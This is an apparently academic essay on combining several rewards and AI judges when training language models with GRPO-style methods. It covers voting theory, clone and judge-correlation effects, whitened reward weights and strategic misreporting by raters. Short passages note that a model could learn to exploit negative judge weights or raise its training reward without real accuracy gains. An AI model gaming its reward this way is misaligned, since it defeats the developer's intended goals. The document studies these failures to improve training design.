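|---|---|---|
| A and B only | +1 | −1 |
| A, B and either C or D (total 5) | −0.65 | −0.76 |
| A, B and an answer that scores 0 on both rewards | +0.93 | +0.46 |

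A is ahead of B in every row, but training suppresses both in the second row and reinforces both in the third. The other answers in a group can change whether training reinforces or suppresses each of two answers, but not which of the two is ahead.

A change of sign is much easier to defend. Probabilities add up to one, so a model can't make every answer more likely. If it produces A, B and C a third of the time each, its average total is 2.27, and a model that improves on this average must give up some of A's probability to C. Leaving out the subtraction wouldn't spare A. Suppose the model has one adjustable number per answer, and the answers' probabilities are in proportion to the exponentials of these numbers. The expected change in A's number is then proportional to

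$$\pi(A)\,\big(r(A) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\big)$$

whether or not the algorithm subtracts a group mean. Without the subtraction, every sampled answer gets a positive push, but C gets a stronger one and A loses ground each time the model samples C. The subtraction mainly makes the updates less noisy.

This defence depends on a condition that Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, spell out. Each answer's reward must depend only on that answer. A raw score does, but a normalised score or a within-group win rate also depends on the other answers. Gao and colleagues work out what GRPO without the division does in such cases. For rewards that treat the other answers symmetrically, the expected update follows

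$$\text{the answer's own expected reward} \;-\; \frac{1}{G-1} \times \text{the expected total reward of the other answers}$$

as both vary with the answer. If an answer raises the rewards of the others in its group, GRPO counts this against it.

Their main example is a bonus for diversity. Suppose two answers are equally good and each gets the same bonus for being different from the other. Subtracting the mean removes the bonus, so GRPO's update is the same for two different good answers as for one good answer sampled twice. With four answers the update gives the bonus a third of its proper weight, and with eight it gives three sevenths. The fraction never reaches half, however large the group. Gao and colleagues propose Team-GRPO, which credits each answer with $G$ times the change it makes to the group's average reward. They tested both methods on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions,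 sampling two answers per question and rewarding the model for reproducing the spread of human opinion. GRPO converged on the majority answer and raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, while Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08.

Win rates within a group always average one half, and normalised rewards always add up to zero. An answer's score can therefore rise only if other answers' scores fall, and training can't raise the group's average. This suits a judge who can compare answers but can't say how good any of them is. It is harder to justify for correctness and length, where the developer has a standard in mind and wants to know whether the model is getting closer to it.

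### Copies of an answer

Suppose three judges rank A above B and two rank B above A. The model also samples C, a slightly worse version of B, and all five judges place it just below B. Three judges now rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. As in the earlier example with these ballots, the Borda count gives B 7 points, A 6 and C 2. With mean win rates as rewards, adding C changes GRPO's advantage for A from +1 to +0.46 and for B from −1 to +0.93, although no judge has changed their mind about A and B. A's mean win rate is still 60%, but B's has risen from 40% to 70% because every judge prefers B to C. Ten answers like C would raise it to 95%.

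*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ballots, with colours as the candidates, to show that standard RLHF violates IIA. This happens because a reward model fitted to raters who disagree ranks answers by Borda count, which violates IIA.

The reversal depends on the judges agreeing that the copy is slightly worse, and on the ranking counting this slight difference as a full point. If they called B and C a tie and split the point between them, A would have 6 points and B and C 4.5 each. Letting judges declare ties therefore helps in this case, but not when the copies are of a third answer. Suppose ten judges rank three answers: five have A, B, C, two have C, A, B and three have B, C, A. The Borda scores are 12 for A, 11 for B and 7 for C. If the model samples C twice and every judge ties the two copies, A gets 17 points and B gets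 19. B ranks above C on eight of the ten lists, while A ranks above C on only five, so each extra copy of C gives B more points than A.

Copies can also change the result of per-reward normalisation, because they change each reward's spread. In a group of A, B, C and D with the scores from the beginning of this section, A leads B by 0.10. If the model samples C three times instead of once, B leads A by 0.01. Researchers in multi-criteria decision making call this effect *rank reversal*. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) traces its systematic study to Belton and Gear, who showed that adding a nearly identical option could reorder the existing ones in the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a method for rating options on several criteria. The problem is more pressing for language models because they routinely produce near-copies, and produce more of them as training concentrates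 their probability on fewer kinds of answer.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, address the problem for reward models. They represent each answer as a point in space, such as a numerical summary of its text, and assume that raters value nearby answers similarly. A training method is *robust to approximate clones* if the effect of adding an answer on the learned rewards shrinks to zero as that answer gets closer to an existing one. They prove that the standard Bradley-Terry fit, with the usual penalty on large rewards, lacks this property.

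To fix this, Procaccia and colleagues weight each answer by the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. Suppose the space is a unit square with answers at three corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last answer at (0.9, 1) lowers the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24. The copy gets 0.395 and the original keeps 0.025, so their combined weight is 0.42, only slightly more than the original had alone. They prove that this weighted fit is robust to approximate clones. It ranks answers by a weighted win rate, so an answer gains little extra from beating many similar answers.

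Procaccia and colleagues also tried both methods on the prompt "Describe Paris". They used GPT-4o-mini to write the descriptions and to simulate three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the original data, the standard reward model gave romance the highest average reward. After they added near-copies, it gave art the highest. The weighted model's averages hardly changed. They built this example to illustrate the problem, and they say it does not show how often near-copies cause problems in practice.

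A developer could use similar weights for win rates within a GRPO group. In the example with ten judges, giving the two copies of C half the weight each would restore A's lead. The weights would not do this in the example with five judges, because everyone there still prefers B to its copy. They also don't provide IIA. Robustness to clones means that a second copy of C has little effect, but the first C can still reverse the order of A and B if it is a new kind of answer.

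Maura-Rivero and colleagues prefer maximal lotteries, the mixtures of answers that also handle cyclic preferences. Clones don't affect these lotteries, which also satisfy a probabilistic form of IIA. With the five judges, the maximal lottery always picks A, whether or not C is included, because A beats each of the other answers by three votes to two. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash Learning from Human Feedback, which trains a model to win comparisons against other policies, approximates these lotteries.

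This suggests a defence of win rates within a group, because long training can undo a reversal. B gains most at first because it beats C. But C loses to both of the others, so the model produces it less and less. Later groups therefore contain mostly A and B, and A beats B. A reward model fitted once to a fixed set of comparisons keeps B on top. Per-reward normalisation doesn't recover either. Once only A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 0.8) remain, their normalised totals are equal however often the model samples each, so A's larger raw score has no effect. However, win rates can fail to settle when preferences run in cycles, since Gao and colleagues show that the updates then need not follow the slope of any fixed objective.

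### Luce's condition on choice probabilities

A second condition, from Duncan Luce's work on how individuals choose, is also called IIA and is easy to confuse with Arrow's. Under this condition, the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options is the same whatever else is available. *A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations* (2026) shows that an adapted form of the condition requires every option to have one fixed number, and that an option's share of any menu is its number divided by the sum of the numbers on the menu.

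Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, criticise reward models for assuming this about people. Suppose half of a population prefers dogs and half prefers cats, and a chatbot has to guess someone's favourite pet. Offered "dog" and "cat", people choose each half the time. If "feline" is added and all three words have equal scores, Luce's condition implies that people choose each a third of the time. But dog lovers have no reason to change their choice, so "dog" should keep its half while "cat" and "feline" share the other.

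The assumption does little harm when raters compare two answers at a time, but it can reverse a reward model's ranking when they choose from longer lists. Xu and colleagues illustrated this with the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, using short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. Suppose 70% of raters prefer the informative style. In comparisons of two answers, the reward model scores GPT-4's answers higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Now suppose each list has one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, and raters who like the informative style pick among those three at random. Each of GPT-4's answers gets 23% of the choices and GPT-3.5's gets 30%, so the best fit scores GPT-3.5's answer higher by 0.25. With such lists, the ranking reverses whenever the majority is smaller than 75%. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, a reward model trained on such lists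 did score GPT-3.5's answers higher.

Critics of the Borda count object that it violates Arrow's condition, which applies to the rule that combines preferences. Luce's condition describes how someone chooses, and reward models are criticised for assuming it of people who don't choose that way. Both criticisms can apply to a Bradley-Terry model, because it assumes Luce's condition about each comparison and its scores violate Arrow's condition when raters disagree.

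Luce's condition also holds for the answers a model produces after ordinary RLHF with fixed rewards, because the relative odds of two answers depend only on their own rewards and starting probabilities. If "dog", "cat" and "feline" start out equally likely and earn equal rewards, the trained model still talks about cats two thirds of the time. A raw sum of rewards guarantees that copies of an answer don't change the order of the other answers, but it doesn't stop an idea from gaining probability because there are more ways to express it.

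### Larger groups and batch-wide statistics

Defenders of relative scoring can reply that C and D are unusual cases in a group of only three answers. In a larger group, each answer has less effect on the mean and standard deviation. For a single reward, *SocialRL* (2026) proves that the error from estimating them within the group shrinks in proportion to $1/G$, where $G$ is the group size.

For yes-or-no rewards, the possible distortion is also limited. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) points out that with up to 16 answers and at least one success and one failure, the standard deviation is at least 0.24. It is at most 0.5, so the exchange rate between two such rewards differs from the rate at equal spreads by a factor of at most about 2.07. If a developer gives correctness more than 2.07 times the weight of format, a correct answer in the wrong format will therefore rank above a wrong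 answer in the right format whenever both rewards vary in the group. With equal weights, a rare format error reverses that order.

Graded scores have no such limit, because normalisation can enlarge even a tiny gap between them. With rewards of this kind, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports faster training and higher rewards without division by the standard deviation. A single extreme score can instead shrink the gaps between the others. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that no GRPO advantage can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ in a group of $G$ answers, or 3.87 in a group of 16. As one answer's score grows without limit, its advantage approaches that ceiling and the other fifteen advantages all approach −0.26, so the differences among them vanish. If each reward is normalised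 separately and this happens to one of them, that reward stops distinguishing the other fifteen answers and the remaining rewards decide their order.

As $G$ grows, the group's statistics approach those of the whole policy, so the order of A and B no longer depends on which answers happened to share their group. This removes the objection based on luck, but Sen's result still applies because the order still depends on what the model tends to produce. B ranks above A if the model often gives answers like C, and below A if it often gives answers like D. As training changes the model, it also changes how one reward is traded for another.

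Statistics from the whole batch change more slowly. In *REINFORCE++*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that GRPO rewards an answer for being better than other answers to the same prompt instead of for being good. One version of their method subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation, with batches of 1,024 answers or more. For complex tasks, they recommend subtracting the group mean, as GRPO does, and then dividing by the batch standard deviation. *TRiMS* (2026) does the same. Keeping the group mean is consistent with the argument about signs, because subtracting it is the harmless part of GRPO's formula.

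In a test of mathematical problem-solving with Python tools, the version with the group mean averaged 24.10% across several benchmarks, compared with 22.58% for GRPO. Hu and colleagues also trained models on only 30 competition problems. GRPO reached 95% on these problems but 0% on the following year's competition, or 0.4% when allowed 16 attempts. REINFORCE++ reached 71% on the training problems and 2.5% on the new ones, or 40% with 16 attempts. On general chat the two methods scored almost the same, 46.7 and 46.8. These results support batch-wide scaling as a way to stabilise training, but they don't test whether it improves the trade-off between rewards. With a raw sum, dividing by a batch-wide standard deviation only changes the size of the update, since every answer in the batch has the same divisor.

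GDPO's batch step has no effect on the order of A and B either, because Liu and colleagues apply it only after adding the rewards. To reduce the dependence on the other sampled answers, a developer would have to normalise each reward across the batch before adding. Suppose both rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over 1,000 answers. A then leads B by 0.20, and adding C lowers the lead only to 0.19. But different prompts then share one scale. If translations of news vary much more in readability than translations of speech, readability will have more influence on the news prompts.

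Ichihara and colleagues took fixed scales from older translations. With these scales, A's lead over B is the same in every group and at every stage of training, and multiplying a reward by ten still makes no difference if the developer measures its scale afterwards. The order still depends on other answers, as Sen's result requires, but those answers are the older translations. The developer picks them before training starts, and the model's later samples can't change them.

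## Whether equal weight gives equal influence

Adding copies of a judge can change the result of a vote, just as adding copies of an answer can. A *judge family* is a set of judges that share a developer, a base model or a type of test, and so tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose five judges compare two answers. Three come from one developer and prefer A, while the other two come from two other developers and prefer B. If each judge has equal weight, A wins with 60% of the vote. If each family has equal weight, B wins with two thirds. If A and B are the whole GRPO group, the weighting rule determines which answer gets an advantage of +1 and which gets −1.

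The argument for weighting by family is that adding judges from one family doesn't increase that family's share of the total weight. If someone adds seven more judges from family A, its share rises from 60% to 83% under equal weight per judge, but stays at one third under equal weight per family. Such an imbalance can arise without anyone intending it, because developers release the same model in several sizes and versions, and a panel built from whatever is available will contain more judges from the companies that release most.

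However, someone has to decide which judges belong to the same family. If the two judges that prefer B are fine-tuned versions of one open model, they form a single family and the vote is a tie. Equal weight per family also ignores accuracy. Suppose the three judges that prefer A always make the same mistakes and are right 90% of the time, while the other two err independently and are each right 60% of the time. The first family's verdict gives odds of 9 to 1 that A is better. Each opposing verdict multiplies those odds by 0.4/0.6, which leaves 4 to 1. Equal weight per family would pick B, even though A is better in 80% of such cases.

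Even if all five judges are equally accurate, the best weights depend on how much more strongly errors correlate within a family than between families. Afrin and Shihab give the weights that minimise the variance of the combined error, which are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the judges' errors and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. If errors correlate at 0.9 within the family of three and at 0.1 otherwise, the family should get 35% of the weight, close to the one third it gets under equal weight per family. If the correlations are 0.44 and 0.39, it should get 56%, close to the 60% it gets under equal weight per judge, and A wins.

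### Nine judges, about two votes

The second pair of correlations is close to what Kohli (2026) measured for real judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The panel had nine models from seven developers, with two each from OpenAI and Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority label counted as correct. Kohli marked each verdict 1 if wrong and 0 if right, then correlated the marks of every two judges. The average correlation was 0.391.

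A formula from survey sampling turns this into an *effective number of votes*, the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much as the panel's. For $k$ judges with an average correlation of $\bar\rho$,

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

Five judges with the same average correlation would already be equivalent to 1.95 independent votes, and adding more judges could never raise that above 1/0.391, or 2.56. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas Kohli calculates that independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

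Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets, SNLI and AlphaNLI, and on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts. Its last row gives the simulated percentage for a majority vote if the same judges erred independently.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of nine judges | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
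| Votes weighted by accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid-Skene weighting | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Simulated independent judges | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

The Dawid-Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. On AlphaNLI, it closed 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the simulation, the best result for either reweighting method on any dataset. Another method, which used the correlations, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than the majority vote on AlphaNLI.

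Kohli concludes that the bottleneck is the judges, not the aggregation rule. The table only partly supports this, because using the best judge alone is also a way of weighting the panel, and it closes 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench, though none of it on MNLI. A developer needs correct answers to find the best judge, but also needs them to weight judges by accuracy. Weighting by accuracy hardly helps because the judges' accuracies are so similar that every judge gets nearly the same weight. On MNLI, they ranged from 64% to 72%.

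The results are also evidence against grouping judges into families by developer. Errors correlated at about 0.44 within the two pairs from the same developer and at 0.39 on average across developers. The three pairs with the highest correlations each combined judges from different developers, and the highest was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each developer, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

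Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, also found no stable effect of model family. They made ten judges by giving five open models two prompts each. Errors correlated 0.08 less within a model family than between families on one dataset, and 0.19 more on another. Three newer judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right about 92% of the time on 400 RewardBench pairs, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.41 independent votes.

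A higher effective number of votes does not guarantee better verdicts. A mixed panel of six strong and five weaker judges was worth 3.83 votes, yet its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for those three strong judges. The formula measures how much the panel's average error varies relative to a typical member's error, so a panel of poor judges can have a high effective number if their errors are very different.

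### Agreement because the judges are right

Kohli and Hossain and colleagues could measure errors because they had trusted answers. In training, a developer often has only the judges' scores. As with ensembles of reward models, the developer cannot tell from these whether the scores are correlated because the judges share knowledge or because they share a mistake. Two judges who never make a mistake agree on everything, so a rule that lowered their weights for agreeing would penalise them for being accurate.

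Even with good estimates of the errors, the weights that minimise variance can be awkward to train on. Suppose one judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1, another's have a standard deviation of 2, and the two correlate at 0.8. The best weights are then 1.33 and −0.33. Subtracting some of the noisier judge's score cancels part of their shared error, which helps when estimating quality. But the reward then falls whenever the noisier judge's score rises and the other's stays the same, so a model could learn to write answers that the noisier judge scores low.

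Hossain and colleagues tested whether knowing about judges' shared errors helps to select reliable verdicts. They tried two filters. The first, based on correlation, ranked comparisons by the effective number of votes behind the majority. The second counted only supporters outside a group of judges with a known weakness. When they altered the reference labels to make that group wrong together, the second filter raised the share of correct verdicts among those it kept by 2.3 to 4.9 percentage points. The first did not help, and lowered the share by up to 3.3 points. On eight sets of factuality questions with unaltered labels, neither filter beat a plain majority vote.

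A judge can also favour answers from models in its own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi judges compare answers by other models from those four families. Answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge of their own family than from the other judges. All the answers in a GRPO group come from one model, so subtracting the group mean would remove a fixed family bonus. But the bonus may vary within a group. Judges favoured text that they found easier to predict, and adjusting for this shrank the estimated family effect by 61%. Since some answers in a group are more predictable than others, a judge related to the model in training might favour that model's most typical answers. Awuni and colleagues studied evaluation and did not test this.

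### Panels of judges in training

No published training experiment appears to compare equal weight per judge with equal weight per family. Kohli's study also measured evaluation rather than training, and used tasks where a verdict is a single word or choice, so it doesn't show what a model trained with such a panel would learn.

The closest test is *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on medical questions and had judges mark eight answers per prompt against a rubric. The trained model scored 0.338 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, when DeepSeek-V3.1 was the only judge and 0.296 when Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite was. Averaging the two judges' marks gave 0.307, well below the better judge alone. The score rose to 0.347 when the researchers ignored the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges' marks differed by more than 30% of the scale.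 They gave each of these answers the average reward of the rest of its group, which makes its advantage zero.

A further refinement gives more weight to the judge that is more certain of its mark. If a judge's probabilities over the possible marks have variance $V$, its weight is $1/(1+V)$. A judge that puts all its probability on 4 gets a weight of 1, and one that splits its probability equally between 2 and 4 gets 0.5, so their combined mark is 3.67 instead of 3.5. With DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini as judges, combining this refinement with the rule for disagreements gave the best score, 0.364. GPT-4o-mini also graded the benchmark, which may have favoured that pair. On science questions with fixed answers, where each result averages five training runs, the best ensemble scored only slightly higher than the best single judge (0.412 against 0.406).

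The judges in each pair came from different developers, so equal weight per judge and equal weight per family were the same rule. The experiment does show that training on an equal average of a good judge and a worse one can bring results down towards those of the worse judge. This agrees with Kohli's comparison with the best single judge.

A single judge may also have to weight people's interests when one answer serves several of them, such as a travel plan for a group. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a judge rate each traveller's satisfaction and assign each traveller a weight. They then reworded the plans without changing their content. With eight travellers, the variance of a plan's score across rewordings was 0.96 with the judge's own weights and 0.72 with equal weights. For example, if one traveller's satisfaction is 9 and another's is 3,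 moving the weights from 50–50 to 55–45 raises the score from 6 to 6.3 although the plan is the same. Equal weights prevent this, but they treat a traveller who needs step-free access like one who would rather skip a museum. Zheng and colleagues therefore propose setting unequal weights from the request alone, before the judge receives any plan.

### Rewards that overlap

Objectives can overlap, just as judges can. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) points out that if several criteria in a rubric describe the same property, equal weights credit it repeatedly. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a method that trains on a random part of the rubric at a time, keeps or drops overlapping criteria together. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each is dropped independently half the time, the requirement disappears only one time in eight. Dropping them together makes it disappear half the time, so the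 model can't rely on it as much. When the three criteria are kept, though, the requirement still counts three times.

*MatrixReward* (2026) instead lowers the weight of a criterion that correlates with others across the sampled answers, and *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) also derives its weights from the correlations between criteria. As with judges' scores, the difficulty is that a developer may still want correlated criteria to count in full. For example, an answer with the wrong diagnosis usually recommends the wrong treatment, so the criteria for diagnosis and treatment will correlate even if the developer cares about both.

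Normalising each reward separately doesn't remove the overlap between rewards. With equal weights, $K$ normalised rewards each have a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage only if they are uncorrelated with each other. Suppose three normalised rewards have equal weights, the first two have a correlation of 0.9, and the third is independent of both. The variance of their sum is $3 + 2 \times 0.9 = 4.8$. The first two rewards each have a correlation of $1.9/\sqrt{4.8}$, or 0.87, with the sum, while the third has a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{4.8}$, or 0.46.

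A reward can also lose its influence during training. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge with four rewards under GDPO and found that the format reward levelled off after about 50 steps. Once nearly all answers tie on a reward, its normalised scores are mostly zero, so its weight hardly matters. To counter this, they raised the weights of rewards still below a target and lowered the others.

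### What a weight is supposed to mean

Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, calculate what happens to a developer's weights when rewards are correlated. Let $\hat A$ be the list of an answer's normalised rewards, $w$ the list of weights and $\Sigma$ now the matrix of correlations between the rewards. The calculation replaces the rewards with the same number of uncorrelated components,

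$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2}\hat A$$

each of which stays as close as possible to one of the original rewards. This step is called *whitening*. The ordinary weighted sum can then be written as

$$w^\top \hat A = (\Sigma^{1/2}w)^\top z$$

so weights of $w$ on the rewards act as *effective weights* of $\Sigma^{1/2}w$ on the components. Their method, WAS-PO, applies $w$ to the components directly, which is the same as applying weights of $\Sigma^{-1/2}w$ to the normalised rewards.

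The next table shows both effects when correctness has a weight of 1 and format has a weight of 0.3.

| Correlation of the rewards | Ordinary sum: effective weights on the components | WAS-PO: weights on the normalised rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0.3 | 1 and 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.03 and 0.45 | 0.99 and 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 1.04 and 0.60 | 1.07 and −0.04 |
| 0.98 | 0.96 and 0.87 | 2.94 and −2.01 |

At a correlation of 0.6, the ordinary sum gives the format component twice its nominal weight. Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer meant by a weight of 0.3, and Olaleye and colleagues distinguish three possible meanings.

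- *The value of a point.* One point for format is worth 0.3 of a point for correctness. The developer wants to maximise the weighted sum of the average raw rewards, and correlation calls for no correction.
- *The weight of a component.* Format should count for 0.3 apart from the variation that it shares with correctness. WAS-PO adopts this reading.
- *The covariance with the total.* The advantage should have a covariance of 0.3 with the normalised format reward. This requires weights of $\Sigma^{-1}w$, an option that Olaleye and colleagues mention but don't pursue.

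Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum treats a weight as the value of a point of reward. This reading suits rewards that measure different things the developer cares about. If correct answers also tend to be well formatted, they have earned both rewards. The case for correcting for correlation between two rewards is stronger when they measure the same thing.

Even then, whitening only partly corrects the double counting. If two rewards are perfect copies, each with a weight of 1, an ordinary sum counts the same reward twice. As the correlation approaches 1, whitening reduces the total weight only to $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. The covariance reading reduces it to 1, as would equal weight per family. But when the weights are unequal, the covariance reading makes the smaller one negative at a lower correlation than whitening does. With weights of 1 and 0.3, it does so at any correlation above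 0.3.

### When whitening reverses a reward

For two rewards with weights $a > b > 0$ and correlation $\rho$, WAS-PO gives the lighter-weighted reward a weight of

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{1+\rho}} - \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

As $\rho$ rises, the second term grows without limit. It overtakes the first when

$$\rho > \frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}$$

Above that threshold, training lowers a reward that the developer wanted to raise. The threshold is 0.80 for weights of 1 and 0.5, and 0.55 for weights of 1 and 0.3. With equal weights it is 1, so whitening reverses neither reward.

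Olaleye and colleagues observed this when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school mathematics. The correctness reward had a weight of 1 and the format reward a weight of 0.3. An answer earned the format reward only if it was correct and presented the result as requested. After ten training steps, 67.5% of answers earned the correctness reward and 66.6% earned both, so the two rewards correlated at about 0.98.

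With the weights from the last row of the table, a correct answer in the right format gets about +0.62 before the final rescaling, and a correct answer in the wrong format gets +4.88. Accordingly, the average format reward fell from 0.67 at step 10 to 0.28 at step 50 and 0.13 at step 500, while accuracy rose from 68% to 81%. Under GDPO, accuracy reached 86% and every correct answer had the right format by the end.

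The correlation itself dropped to about 0.41 by step 50, below the threshold, because so many correct answers now had the wrong format. But WAS-PO uses a slow moving average of past correlations to keep its estimate steady, so it continued to penalise the format.

The gate on the format reward created most of this correlation. A developer gates a reward so that it also depends on correctness, and whitening then removes part of what the gate added.

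### Higher training reward, no gain in accuracy

Olaleye and colleagues also compared the methods on tool calling, with two to four rewards: correctness, format, length and the structure of the call. The table gives the average weighted reward during training, with accuracy on new prompts in brackets. Rewards are comparable only within a row. The first two rows average seven runs. The last row averages three runs for the training reward and two for accuracy.

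| | Summed-reward GRPO | GDPO | WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rewards | 0.986 (47.9%) | 0.985 (47.4%) | 0.970 (45.7%) |
| Three rewards | 1.013 (39.7%) | 1.089 (44.6%) | 1.130 (43.8%) |
| Four rewards | 1.116 (51.9%) | 1.257 (51.6%) | 1.306 (48.6%) |

With three and four rewards, WAS-PO earned a higher training reward than GDPO in all ten paired runs, but it was no more accurate on new prompts, and with four rewards it was three points less accurate. The secondary rewards nearly duplicated a test of whether correctness was above zero, so a model could raise its total training reward without getting more calls exactly right.

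The comparison also tests two changes at once, because WAS-PO whitens the rewards and normalises them across the whole batch, while GDPO normalises them within each group. Olaleye and colleagues separated the two changes only for the case of two rewards. Over three runs, batch-wide normalisation without whitening scored 0.965, and adding whitening raised this to 0.972, still below GDPO's 0.986. Batch-wide normalisation therefore probably caused the lower score. Repeat runs differed by about 0.006, so the benefit of whitening could be chance. Nobody has run the same check with three or four rewards, where the gains appeared.

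WAS-PO gave length a negative weight on average in the runs with three and four rewards, but none of these runs collapsed as the mathematics runs did. Among calls that passed the gate, the length reward varied only between 0.61 and about 0.76, so the model had little to gain by lowering it. In mathematics, the model could give up the format reward entirely and still answer correctly.

Olaleye and colleagues do not recommend WAS-PO for improving accuracy on new prompts. They advise developers to merge near-duplicate rewards or leave them unwhitened, and to whiten a safety reward only if its final weight is guaranteed to be zero or above. A safety reward with a small weight and a strong correlation with helpfulness would meet the condition for reversal, and training would make the model less safe even if both rewards were accurate.

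## Who can change the result by misreporting

So far we have assumed that every source reports its true scores. But a rater may be able to get a result they like better by submitting scores or rankings they don't hold, which is called *manipulation*. A rule is *strategyproof* if no rater can ever gain this way, whatever the other raters report.

Several parties to language-model training have a reason to misreport. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) notes that paid raters may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, and that a platform's contracts determine who the raters are. Organisations that supply reward models may also have their own interests. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine hospitals with different specialties that share the cost of one model, and each wants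 the model to suit its own work. Users who rate a chatbot's answers could organise to promote a product or a political view.

An automated judge with fixed parameters has no motive to misreport. But because the aggregation rule receives only numbers, a faulty judge that scores an answer 1,000 on a scale that should end at 10, or an attacker who alters a judge's scores, has the same effect as a rater who lies. A rule that raters can manipulate by misreporting can therefore also be distorted by biased or corrupted scores.

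### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that, under three conditions, hardly any voting rule is strategyproof.

- Voters may hold any ranking of the candidates.
- The rule always picks a single winner and does not use chance.
- At least three candidates can win.

Every strategyproof rule of this kind is a dictatorship, in which one voter's favourite always wins. With only two candidates, majority voting is strategyproof, because voting against one's favourite can only hurt that candidate. Gibbard's version of the theorem also covers ballots with scores, so asking for scores instead of rankings doesn't avoid the problem.

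Training a language model produces a lottery over answers. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) extends the analysis to rules that produce lotteries. He proves that a strategyproof rule must draw at random from rules in which only one voter can affect the result and rules in which only two fixed candidates can win. If the rule must also never elect a candidate when every voter prefers another, it must be *random dictatorship*, which draws one voter at random and elects that voter's favourite.

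For a language model, random dictatorship would mean giving each answer with probability equal to the share of raters who rank it first. Suppose half the raters like a blunt answer best, the other half like a refusal best, and all of them consider a careful answer nearly as good as their favourite. The model would never give the careful answer. Ties, which are common in training (for example, among correct answers), cause a further problem. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no extension of random dictatorship to voters who can rank options equally is both efficient and strategyproof, even under a much weaker definition of strategyproofness.

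### One false report under five rules

Suppose three raters score four answers, A, B, C and D, out of 10. The first gives A 8, B 7, C 4 and D 1. The other two each give A 7, B 8, C 4 and D 1. The first rater then changes A's score to 10 and B's to 0. The table shows A's lead over B before and after the change.

| Rule | Honest scores | After the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw scores | −1 | +8 |
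| Sum after per-reward normalisation | −0.37 | +1.84 |
| Borda count | −1 | +1 |
| Minimum | 0 | +7 |
| Median | −1 | −1 |

With a raw sum, only the scale limits the first rater's influence. If the rater could report 1,000 for A, the other two raters' scores would hardly matter, and GRPO would give A an advantage of about +1.73 and each other answer about −0.58. A fixed scale from 0 to 10 prevents this, but it still gives raters who report only 0s and 10s more influence than honest raters who give moderate scores.

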